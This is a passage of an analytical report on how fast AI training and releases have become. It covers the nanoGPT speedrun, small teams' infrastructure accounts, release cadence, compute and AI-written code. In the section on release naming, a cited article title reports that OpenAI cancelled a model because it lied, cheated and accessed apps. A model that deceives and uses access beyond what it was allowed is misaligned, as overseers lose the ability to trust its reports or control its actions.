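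Two runs of identical code end with slightly different losses, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that their average loss is below the target (p < 0.01). Times also vary from machine to machine, so contestants rerun the previous record on their own machine and claim only the difference. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example. The official record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on a contributor's machine. The contributor's change cut that to 86.22, so the official record fell by 0.52 seconds to 85.58. This is a much better comparison than a company's account of its work before and after adopting Kubernetes.

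Records 22 to 25 turned out to average a loss of about 3.281, just over the limit. Jordan let them stand because he thought an earlier change of his own had probably caused the excess.

### From 45 minutes to 81 seconds

The table gives selected records. Those up to October 2025 come from the list in *Modded-NanoGPT*. The others come from *Aster* (2026), a paper on an AI system that set a record, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), a Yale student's account of work with two classmates.

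| Date | Time in minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's baseline |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate, newer method of encoding token positions |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Several changes to the network's design |
| 18 October 2024 | 12.0 | Newer version of PyTorch |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 | Changes to attention and the optimizer |
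| 3 September 2025 | 2.73 | Flash Attention 3, a faster attention library |
| 24 October 2025 | 2.35 | NorMuon, a variant of Muon |
| early 2026 | 1.59 | Better use of GPU memory, found by Aster |
| May 2026 | 1.35 | Adjustable correction to attention |

Training time fell from 2,700 seconds to 81.2 in two years, a factor of about 33, or an average factor of 5.8 a year. Training became 15 times faster in the first eight months but only 2.2 times faster in the next sixteen, a factor of about 1.8 a year.

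Early progress was fast because contestants started from an old design. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6 times. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* counts from GPT-2's training in 2019 and finds that efficiency at a fixed model size has improved by only about 1.6 times a year.

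Most of the speedup came from learning more from each token. By February 2025, the record run needed 0.73 billion tokens, while Karpathy's had needed 10 billion. It used 14 times fewer tokens and finished 15 times faster, so the machine processed each token only about 1.1 times faster. Gundlach also attributes a speedup of about 1.1 times to software efficiency over the whole contest. But Karpathy's baseline already ran on well-tuned free software, so these figures exclude any time that software had already saved.

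Engineering mattered more later. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists about 28 seconds of savings from 2025, and nine of those seconds came from engineering, such as loading data in the background.

### How three of the changes work

**Muon** is an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam, the usual choice, sets the size of each weight's change separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights as one matrix. Any matrix of changes can be split into separate directions, each with its own strength, and usually a few are much stronger than the rest. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal, so the model also learns from the weaker directions.

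Splitting the matrix exactly would be too slow. Instead, Muon repeats a short series of matrix multiplications that changes every strength x in the same way:

new x = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Suppose two directions have strengths of 10 and 1. Muon first scales the whole matrix down, which reduces the strengths to 0.995 and 0.100. One pass of the formula gives 0.70 and 0.34, and a second gives 1.11 and 0.99. After the fifth pass they are nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.71.

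Jordan estimates that the model learns about 1.5 times as much from each token with Muon, for less than 2% extra running time.

**FlexAttention** is a part of PyTorch that turns a programmer's rule for which earlier tokens each token can look back at into fast GPU code. The old code cut the text into pieces of 1,024 tokens, and each token looked back at everything before it in its piece. FlexAttention let a contributor train on stretches of about 64,000 tokens, with each token looking back over a limited window. Training time fell by 30%, and according to METR the contributor's work was essentially moving to the new library. Two simple upgrades of PyTorch saved a further 8% and 2%. These are some of the clearest measurements of what open-source tools contribute, although they apply to a training run of a few minutes.

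**The bigram hash embedding** gives the model information about pairs of tokens. A language model normally starts by looking up a list of learned numbers for each token. In January, *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) added a second lookup for each pair of neighbouring tokens, so "New York" can have its own entry. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, so a fixed rule called a hash assigns them to a much smaller table, where some pairs share an entry. The model then needed 1,600 training steps instead of 1,765. Together with a fix for a bug introduced by an earlier record, this saved 5.6 seconds.

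### Which changes work in larger models

Muon has spread furthest beyond the speedrun. METR reports that Moonshot used it for Kimi K2 and Z.ai for GLM-4.5. Both models came out in mid-2025, less than a year after Muon's first record, and Kimi K2 has about 8,000 times as many parameters as the speedrun model. If Muon's 1.5-fold advantage held at that size, the 60 days of pretraining in the invented 200-day cycle would shrink to about 41, saving more than faster checkpoints and recovery combined (12.6 days). The advantage may not hold at that size, though. Two large developers chose Muon, but that doesn't show how many days it saved them.

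Tests on somewhat larger models suggest that much of the early gain carries over. In October 2024, Jordan scaled the speedrun code up to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which matched the largest GPT-2 on a language test for $233, against $576 for Karpathy's version. That is a 2.5-fold saving, compared with a speedup of about 3.5 times on the small model at that point. The speedrun also has a second track, with a 350-million-parameter baseline and a target loss of 2.92. Its first record after the baseline, in January 2025, simply scaled up the small track's code and cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup. The small track had reached a 15-fold speedup by then.

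In both cases the larger model got roughly three-quarters of the speed-up. The share is probably lower for later records, because the early ones mostly applied published ideas already known to work elsewhere. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is also far smaller than a frontier model.

In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says that many improvements to his nanochat project, another small open-source training project, came from the speedrun. Nanochat accepts a change only if it works for models of different sizes, so these ideas have at least passed a test that the speedrun doesn't require.

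Jordan doesn't expect every method to scale, and singles out those that put extra constraints on the network, such as the "logit softcap", which limits how extreme the model's raw next-token scores can be. Other changes have already failed at a modest increase in scale. For example, the small track adopted an 8-bit number format for the model's output layer in January 2025, and a record-setting run on the larger track dropped it three months later.

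### How much is tuning to one task

By 2026 the recipe was tuned so closely to its task that even good ideas often made it worse. The Yale students tried a couple of dozen changes, and most failed. Several new optimizers needed more than 1,500 steps to become effective, which is longer than the whole run. Such methods might still work well in pretraining runs of hundreds of thousands of steps, so failing in the speedrun is weak evidence against an idea.

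Their successful change shows how contestants turn a better model into a shorter run. Cutting 30 of the 1,440 steps saved 1.6 seconds but raised the loss to 3.283, over the limit. They then added a small correction to the attention layers, with 36 adjustable numbers that start at zero. The correction added about a second of computing but lowered the loss enough for the shorter run to pass, for a net saving of roughly 0.6 seconds. djdumpling argues that an addition only has to be better than nothing, whereas a replacement has to beat a component that others have tuned for months.

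Labs can't tune large models this finely. Ten runs of the current record take 14 minutes of training and cost about $4 at $2 per GPU-hour, but nobody can train a trillion-parameter model ten times to check a 0.7% improvement.

### Sharing or competition

The contest requires people to share their code, so no comparison can fully separate the two. Sharing clearly matters, because each contestant starts from the fastest code so far. Muon also depended on sharing. Jordan got the idea for Muon's fast formula from a draft paper that Jeremy Bernstein, one of its writers, sent him, and Jordan says the exact method would have been too slow to be useful. In *Removing H2D Movement in Bigram Hash Embedding*, dhruvji describes finding the project through a tweet about the bigram record and submitting a patch that saved 0.2 seconds.

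Records came at an uneven pace, even though the code was public throughout. Nobody set one between early June and October 2024. Contributors then set 19 in under four months, but none between late January and late May 2025. The pace seems to have depended on whether a few skilled people were paying attention, and a contest is good at attracting them. METR found that ten of the 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the total speed-up.

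METR also estimates that all the records up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours of work, less than one person's working year. This figure is rough because METR used an AI model to estimate the hours from the code, then raised the estimates by 58% to match what two contributors remembered about six records. One of those contributors had also spent about 500 hours thinking and chatting about ideas. Since early 2025, each 1% improvement has taken about 16 hours, much of it spent on ideas that failed.

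*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a similar contest for models that make predictions from tables of data, in which training time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92. Like the nanoGPT speedrun, that contest combines sharing with competition and may have started from a slow baseline.

### AI agents in the contest

Four of the first 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. Three made training about 1% to 2% faster. In the fourth, an AI system called Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow, but not clearly different from recent human ones. AI also helped with records that don't credit it. For example, the Yale students got some of their ideas from research sessions with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

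For its July study, METR had six models work on their own to improve on a speedrun record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 and five days for each run. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models only pursued apparent gains that were random variation. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas but described the ideas as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

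Agents have done more on another track, which counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 runs. Opus cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The agents made progress by combining and tuning methods that people had published during the contest. When Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas, they made none, so in this case the pace of progress depended heavily on people sharing their methods.

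By August, newer models needed less help. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models without internet access started from 3,290 training steps, when the best human entry took 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in about nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human entry, while Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. The winning ideas all resembled published ones, which the models may have learned during training.

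## Small teams training large models with open tools

Contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun start with a working machine, prepared data and a recipe that others have already tuned. A small organisation training a large model, often on hundreds of machines, has to get all of these for itself. Several teams that started from open tools have published how long the work took and what went wrong.

### Preparing 511 machines

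In 2024 Imbue, a small AI company, trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch in "a few months". Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes how its engineers and the provider Voltage Park prepared the cluster of 4,088 H100 GPUs, with eight in each of 511 machines. More than 12,000 connections had to work almost perfectly, because one unreliable link could slow the whole run.

The work went roughly like this:

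1. The engineers installed an operating system on one machine by hand, then used that machine to install it on the others over the network. About 10% of the machines (some 50) failed to boot, mostly because of physical faults such as miswired cables, broken power supplies and GPUs that didn't show up.
2. They tested each machine on its own. Bad GPUs typically failed within a couple of hours. On about a quarter of the machines, the internal cables had to go back into their sockets, probably because they came loose whenever somebody worked on the GPUs.
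3. They connected the network. The management software couldn't detect its 320 switches, because a design mistake had split the top layer into eight separate networks. After the rewiring, almost every switch port reported overheating before it had carried any data. Gaps between the switches were letting hot air flow back to the front.
4. They stress-tested the network. Many links failed only under load, so the engineers pushed as much data as possible through every port at once. They kept the ports that survived and disabled the others or sent them for repair.

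Imbue doesn't say how long these steps took, but its engineers used healthy machines while others were under repair and ran training jobs on 100 to 200 machines before the network was reliable.

Machines also kept breaking. Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3% of machines with the newest hardware break each week, which would be 15 of its 511. A few bad machines caused most of the trouble, so the engineers gradually built a "golden" set of reliable ones. They also found it helpful to have 10–20% more machines than a run needed, which on this cluster would leave about 425 to 465 for the run.

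Free software installed the operating systems, ran the containers and collected measurements. Kraken, an open-source tool that lets machines copy containers from one another, caused almost no trouble. But most of the early faults were physical, and software can help find those but not fix them. How quickly a small team gets started therefore depends heavily on whether its provider has already tested the cluster.

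### Working out why training is slow

Once the machines worked, training often ran slower than it should have. Imbue's engineers learned to guess the cause from the pattern:

- If the speed was under a tenth of what they expected from the start, the usual cause was a network fault such as a dead switch.
- A steady 30% could mean that one machine had the wrong setting for sending data directly between GPUs and the network.
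- A steady 60–80% usually meant faulty network links.
- Drops to 70% every 15 seconds came from overheating or failing power supplies.
- A gradual decline that disappeared after a restart came from Python's garbage collection, in which a program pauses to free memory it no longer needs.

Garbage collection slowed training so much because every GPU waits for the slowest one. If 100 processes each pause for one second every ten minutes, the run can lose 100 seconds in that time when the pauses all happen at different times, but only one second when they coincide. Imbue's engineers scheduled the pauses to coincide, and the decline disappeared.

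One check for stalls in communication between machines could take 12 to 24 hours to find a problem, so the engineers usually ran it only on new or suspect machines. They automated the quicker checks, which give a pass or fail result for each machine, and published the code. Other teams can reuse these checks, which probably saves more time than the general-purpose tools did, because the engineers wrote the checks after encountering the faults.

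### SmolLM3: three months, with a restart

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives a fuller account of how the time is spent. It describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens with 384 H100s, in a project of roughly three months. Pretraining and its experiments used 437,760 GPU-hours. The main run took 63% of these, more than 100 comparison experiments took 26%, and an unplanned restart and its debugging took 11%. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total would cost about $875,000.

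In the smallest experiments, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter model for a day and a half on one eight-GPU machine. It could run 24 of these at once on the 192 GPUs it used for experiments, so 100 such experiments would take about a week. Many experiments used the full 3-billion-parameter model and took longer.

Four problems then appeared when the main run started, although the experiments had gone smoothly:

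1. The speed collapsed within hours. The 24 terabytes of training data had overfilled the shared storage, which kept moving pieces out to slower storage. The team copied the data onto every machine instead. Loading it onto a replacement machine took an hour and a half at best, so they kept a spare with the data already in place.
2. The speed still dropped sharply at times. The part of Hugging Face's training framework, nanotron, that feeds in data was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run. The team replaced it with a loader derived from Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which had worked for an earlier model.
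3. The training error became noisy, because the replacement loader read long documents from start to finish without mixing them. Shuffling the data in advance took about an hour.
4. After two days and a trillion tokens, the model scored worse than Hugging Face's older 1.7-billion-parameter model had at the same point. The new model didn't fit on one GPU during training, so nanotron split it across two and mistakenly gave both the same random seed. The two halves began with related weights, and the model learned less efficiently.

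The fourth problem used the most machine time, because the team had to restart training. The training error had looked normal, and the team noticed the bug only because it had saved test scores from the older model. Finding the cause took a day, but the lost run and the debugging used seven days of machine time (three on all 384 GPUs and four on half of them), or nearly 8% of a three-month project.

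Two of the four problems came from Hugging Face's open framework, and the fix for one of them came from Nvidia's open code. So shared code saved time here, mainly because the team knew of an older version that worked. A team without an earlier model to compare against might have trained for a month before noticing the seed bug.

The main run took 30 days, including downtime. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* gives 24 days of training, so interruptions probably account for the difference.

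### Olmo 3 and Trinity Large

Olmo 3's training lost time in a similar way. Ettinger and colleagues count 56 days for their 32-billion-parameter model. The first stage of pretraining took 9.5 of those days on 512 GPUs and another 35 on 1,024. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, the 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 32 days on 1,024 GPUs, but the run used the equivalent of about 40. Crashes and other engineering problems seem to account for the difference of about eight days.

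The 56 days cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding salaries, data preparation and the earlier experiments. The report has 67 authors, about 30 of them core contributors.

Arcee AI, an American start-up with 30 employees, trained Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. VentureBeat reports that training took 33 days and cost about $20 million, out of the company's total capital of just under $50 million. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, the company used 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs. Datology helped with the data and Prime Intellect with the computing.

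The $20 million probably covers far more than the final run, which used 2,048 GPUs for 33 days, or 1.6 million GPU-hours. If the money had paid only for that run, each GPU-hour would have cost over $12, about six times the price in the Olmo 3 calculation. Salaries, data and Arcee's smaller models could explain much of the difference.

### Starting from someone else's weights

Prime Intellect avoided pretraining for INTELLECT-3. Senghaas and colleagues started from the open weights of GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model from Z.ai. Post-training, including experiments, took two months on 512 H200 GPUs. INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's own post-trained version on all six of the team's benchmarks, for example by 88.0 to 82.0 on a 2025 mathematics competition.

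Two months is still much longer than the nine days Olmo 3's post-training took. The Olmo 3 team already had its recipe, while Prime Intellect's two months included some of the search for one. Prime Intellect also had to build software first. Senghaas and colleagues write in their announcement of the model that they had spent the previous six months testing their reinforcement-learning system for speed and stability. The two months of training probably fall within those six.

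Post-training can take months even when the base model is free. The Allen Institute developed Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 between mid-July and 21 November 2024, with more than 20 authors and 100 to 600 GPUs in use at any time, according to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. Most experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model and finished in under a day, so most of the four months went on deciding what to try, preparing data and repeating the cycle, which a faster framework wouldn't have shortened much.

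The table compares the projects that published the most about their software. Cost figures marked "estimate" use $2 per GPU-hour and cover only computing.

| Model | People | GPUs | Time | Cost | Borrowed software | Own software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbue, 70 billion parameters | "small team" | 4,088 H100 | a few months in total | not given | PyTorch, Docker, Kraken | health checks, automatic restarts |
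| SmolLM3, 3 billion | not given | 384 H100 | three months in total, 30 days for the main run | $0.9 million (estimate, without post-training) | PyTorch, Slurm, data loader derived from Megatron-LM | nanotron, TRL, data and testing tools |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 67 authors | 1,024 H100 | 47 days of pretraining, 9 of post-training | $2.75 million | PyTorch, fast attention code | OLMo-core, Open Instruct |
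| INTELLECT-3, 106 billion | 22 authors | 512 H200 | two months, post-training only | $1.5 million (estimate) | PyTorch, vLLM, parts of TorchTitan, Slurm | prime-rl, task library, code sandboxes |
| Trinity Large, 400 billion | company of 30 | 2,048 B300 | 33 days of training | about $20 million | TorchTitan | not given |

Few teams count their failures as carefully as Hugging Face did. For example, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, a 2026 report on a model built with Nvidia's open libraries, lists about 53,000 GPU-hours, excluding discarded runs, retries and comparison experiments. The listed work would take little more than four days on 512 GPUs, which is a poor guide to how long the team needed.

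### Too many libraries

Choosing among open tools also takes time. The Baseten engineer who called open-source training "a mess" lists more than 20 libraries and says it is hard for a newcomer to tell which ones matter. Megatron, DeepSpeed, TorchTitan and PyTorch's built-in tools, for example, can all split a large model across GPUs. Hugging Face compares four frameworks for pretraining and 11 for post-training.

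Choosing a training framework is difficult because the well-tested ones are also the hardest to change. Megatron-LM has about 269,000 lines of code, and Hugging Face considers it hard for beginners. TorchTitan has about 9,000, so a researcher can read and modify it, but it is newer and has fewer features.

With so many options, some combinations get little testing. In one of the Baseten engineer's examples, a training run ran out of memory because of a bug in how TorchTitan combined two standard features: splitting the model across GPUs and recalculating intermediate results to save memory. Baseten's researchers often run into such combinations because they want to train any model, at any length of text, with any method. Baseten's in-house packages use Megatron for now, but the company could replace it later.

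Arcee had a better experience with TorchTitan, or at least completed its training run with it. *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (Sirovatka, 2026) lists it as the only training framework for the 400-billion-parameter model. Sirovatka had also worked on INTELLECT-3, which used parts of TorchTitan. That experience may explain much of the difference, since an open framework seems to save the most time for people who already know its weaknesses.

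Updates can cause trouble too. Sirovatka reports losing 10% of training speed after upgrading PyTorch. If the loss had not been corrected, a 33-day run would have taken almost 37 days. PyTorch upgrades made training faster in the nanoGPT speedrun, so teams have to test each new version on their own model. Hugging Face warns that skipping such tests can lead to days of debugging. Sirovatka also found it unpleasant to be the first user of a new cluster, and called torchFT, an open library for training through failures, "nice in theory".

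Missing features in open tools show up mostly at scale, as Prime Intellect found with vLLM and Kubernetes. Imbue changed Nvidia's communication library because it couldn't tell which machine had caused a run to stall. The Allen Institute's OLMo-core didn't yet support reinforcement learning when Olmo 3 came out, so the team used a separate library for post-training. A year later, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes extending OLMo-core to mixture-of-experts models.

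Hugging Face still argues for using frameworks, because small mistakes in a home-made reinforcement-learning algorithm can waste days of computing. It has an interest in the argument because it maintains one of these frameworks, TRL, but the argument fits the other teams' choices, since all of them kept PyTorch. Many developers modify a shared library instead of starting from scratch, as Thinking Machines Lab did with TorchTitan. Hugging Face works on a private copy of TRL and later adds its improvements to the public version.

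None of these teams gives the total time it lost to faulty tools. The closest figure comes from Hugging Face, which reports losing seven days of machine time to a single bug.

### How long the work would have taken otherwise

Two Hugging Face projects allow a rough comparison. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, the company organised an effort to build an open equivalent, BLOOM. Dozens of people worked for a year on the training software, the data and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) before pretraining the 175-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's later model, SmolLM3, took three months.

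Better open tools and data probably explain part of the improvement. SmolLM3's developers reused large public datasets, some of which they had built for earlier models, and started from a design that already worked. But BLOOM had 58 times as many parameters, was trained on older chips and was developed by a much more loosely organised group. Hugging Face's engineers also gained years of experience between the two projects. BLOOM also used DeepSpeed, an open-source library, so the comparison is between two generations of open tools.

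Published recipes may matter more than the code. Interconnects estimates that two to four engineers could apply Tülu's methods, which took more than 20 authors to develop, and that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. These figures are one experienced practitioner's judgement, not measurements. The same post calls computing power the main bottleneck for all such projects and advises companies with fewer than 500 H100s against trying to build a state-of-the-art model of more than 7 billion parameters.

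No team has built the same model with and without open tools, so the number of days saved is unknown. The evidence that open tools let small teams enter the field is stronger. A company of 30 people could not have written its own PyTorch, and Prime Intellect's 22 authors could not easily have pretrained a model like GLM-4.5-Air on 512 GPUs before improving it. Without open tools, Arcee and Prime Intellect would probably have built a smaller model or none at all, rather than the same model a few months later.

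## Other causes of faster releases: more compute, in-house systems and AI-written code

AI companies release models far more often than they did in 2020, and advocates of better tooling often cite this as evidence that it speeds up development. Over the same period, the companies also bought much more computing power, changed how they train models and began using AI to write much of their code.

### Release dates since 2020

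The table lists the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, leaving out many smaller versions.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (May) | – | – |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 (March) | – | PaLM (April, paper only) |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March) | Claude (March), Claude 2 (July) | PaLM 2 (May), Gemini 1.0 (December) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1-preview (September) | Claude 3 (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Gemini 1.5 (February), Gemini 2.0 (December) |
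| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.2 (December) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude 4 (May), Opus 4.5 (November) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 (spring), GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April, limited release), Fable 5 (June), Opus 5.5 (September), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | Gemini 3.5 (spring), Gemini 4 (October and November) |

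OpenAI took 34 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In 2026 it went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two.

Several counts show that the gap between releases has shrunk. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, finds that flagship models from seven labs came out an average of 38 days apart in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The labs released 23 more in the first half of 2026, or one every eight days. Berjikly, in *Still So Early*, looks only at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and finds a gap of 51 days in 2023 and 15 in 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) covers 223 releases from ten labs, 63 of them from OpenAI.

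These gaps are between consecutive releases across all the labs, so they make each lab's releases look more frequent than they are. If seven labs together release a model every 14 days, each lab releases one about every 98 days on average. At the 2026 rate, it would be about every 55 days. Adding an eighth lab to the list would shorten the gap even if no lab worked faster.

Releases have still sped up, but unevenly. Keenable also tracks the time between models that took the lead on benchmarks, averaged over five records. This average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. *Plotting AI model release cadence* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic were accelerating, while Google's pace was nearly flat through 2025 and jumped in the second quarter of 2026. DeepSeek kept to about one release a quarter.

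DeepSeek's steady release pace counts against the idea that shared tools drive the acceleration. PyTorch and Kubernetes are free to everyone, and DeepSeek's engineers write infrastructure code that other companies copy. OpenAI and Anthropic more likely sped up because of something DeepSeek has less of, and chips are the obvious candidate.

### A shorter gap without a shorter cycle

A company can halve the gap between its releases without developing any model faster. Suppose each model takes 240 days to develop and the company starts a new one every 60 days. It then releases a model every 60 days, with four in progress at any time. To release one every 30 days, it could start projects twice as often, which would take more people and machines but not better tools.

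Anthropic's unreleased models seem to show this kind of overlap. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Nobody outside the company knows when the runs started, so how long they took is also unknown.

Naming also affects the apparent pace of releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Skynet With A Press Office*). A tracker can count these two generations as seven releases.

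Many releases also reuse an earlier pretrained model. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". In the hypothetical 200-day cycle, a release like that would skip the 60 days of pretraining and probably much of the setup.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 was the later and better model. Using more would have taken longer, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to wait because of competition. Including experiments, developing GPT-5 probably still took more computing power than developing GPT-4.5.

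Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. If a lab's best internal model gains one point a month on some test and the lab releases a model every six months, the public version is three months old on average. If the lab switches to monthly releases, the average age drops to half a month and the public score rises by about 2.5 points, even though the lab is still gaining one point a month.

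The best public models have improved at a steady rate since September 2024, by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Over roughly the same time, Segreto's count of releases almost quadrupled, from 12 in 2024 to an annual rate of 46 in 2026. So the labs seem to have mostly divided the same progress into smaller steps.

### More chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training runs got longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so the remaining factor of 3.6 came from bigger clusters, faster chips and better use of them. A lab that kept training the same size of model could have cut its training time by more than two-thirds each year, but labs mostly trained bigger models instead.

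Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. A middle estimate of 63,000 GPUs for 122 days comes to 184 million GPU-hours, about six times the 30.84 million listed in Meta's model card for the largest Llama 3 model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about five months after training probably ended, and cluster software would not have shortened that wait much.

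The final run is the smaller part of the bill. Epoch AI worked out OpenAI's 2024 spending from documents that the company had shown to investors:

- $3 billion went on training.
- Research cost $1 billion a year in the accounts, which spread it over several years. Epoch AI assumes two, so it counts $2 billion as spent in 2024.
- Running models for users cost another $1.8 billion, which the estimate of research and development leaves out.

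This makes about $5 billion for research and development. The final runs of released models accounted for about $500 million of it, and the other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. These figures are rough because the documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the end of that year, and because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research". Still, the final runs would be the larger part only if they cost several times what Epoch AI estimates.

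Spending then grew quickly. OpenAI projected about $9 billion for research and development computing in 2025, 1.8 times the 2024 figure. A lab could not get similar growth in computing every year by changing its scheduler.

### Better training methods

Reasoning models are the clearest example of a new method that sped up progress. On Epoch AI's index, the best reasoning models since o1-preview and o1-mini have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Reinforcement learning made these gains possible, and also made it worthwhile to release improved versions of a model without repeating pretraining.

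Methods are hard to separate from tools because tools help researchers run the experiments that lead to new methods. Open code also spreads methods, as it did with the Muon optimizer. Lambert argues that followers save work by learning from others. If so, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their computing on final runs. Denain and Wu checked this using the share prospectuses of two Chinese companies. MiniMax's share fits the prediction, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's. Without one video model, Hailuo, MiniMax's share drops from 22.6% to about 12%, though the lower figure is a lower bound. With three companies and wide margins of error, this is almost no evidence either way.

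### What faster tools can do when chips are scarce

Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips for experiments, and each experiment needs 1,000 chips for three days. The lab can run ten at a time, so 100 experiments take 30 days. If a new tool cuts the time to prepare an experiment from a day to an hour, researchers finish the first ten sooner. Later experiments would be ready before chips were free even without the tool, so their pace depends on the number of chips.

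Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) summarises an OpenAI report in which the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. By then, OpenAI's researchers were using its coding agent, Codex, much more, but they also had more chips, and the company doesn't say how much each contributed. It warned that computing power could become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

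Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that puts numbers on the argument. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on "compute multipliers", which are improvements in method that get more out of the same chips. Finding these takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If both matter equally, then

speed of discovery = √(researchers' speed × chips for experiments)

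with each quantity measured relative to where it started. Making researchers twice as fast therefore speeds up discovery by a factor of only 1.41, because they still have the same number of chips.

Discoveries account for only part of progress, because training runs also get bigger every year. Cotra estimates that discoveries would have to come 2.5 to 3 times faster to double the overall pace of progress, which implies that they account for between half and two-thirds of it. The table applies this estimate to some hypothetical improvements.

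| Improvement | Speed of discovery | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tools save each researcher a quarter of their time | 1.15 times | 1.08–1.10 times |
| Existing chips do 25% more useful work | 1.12 times | 1.06–1.08 times |
| Both together | 1.29 times | 1.15–1.19 times |
| Twice as many chips for experiments | 1.41 times | 1.21–1.28 times |

Even saving every researcher a quarter of their time would speed up progress by a tenth at most. This estimate relies on Cotra's assumption of equal weighting, and if chips matter less than Cotra assumes, the speedup from tools would be larger.

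Good engineering gets more out of the chips a lab already has, which has the same effect as buying more. Experiments have the most room for this kind of improvement. Even for final runs, Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves only 15–35% of a chip's theoretical speed and reinforcement learning 5–20%. Some of that gap is unavoidable, but if OpenAI had got 10% more out of the $4.5 billion it spent on experiments and other work in 2024, it would have gained the equivalent of $450 million, nearly the cost of all its final runs.

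The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves OpenAI's models, cutting the cost of serving by 20%. At that rate, the same chips can do 1.25 times as much work, and OpenAI can give chips it no longer needs for serving to researchers.

The reply is sound, but better scheduling can only recover the time chips sit idle. If chips are busy 70% of the time, perfect scheduling would make them 1.43 times as productive, a gain that can't be repeated. OpenAI's spending grew by a larger factor in a single year.

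### Code written by AI

AI agents now do much of the work needed to get from a researcher's idea to a result. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because Claude wrote it. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code. Even perfect code-writing would have a limited effect, because researchers' other work would still take time (Amdahl's law). If researchers had spent 40% of their time writing code and that time fell to zero, they would be 1.67 times as fast.

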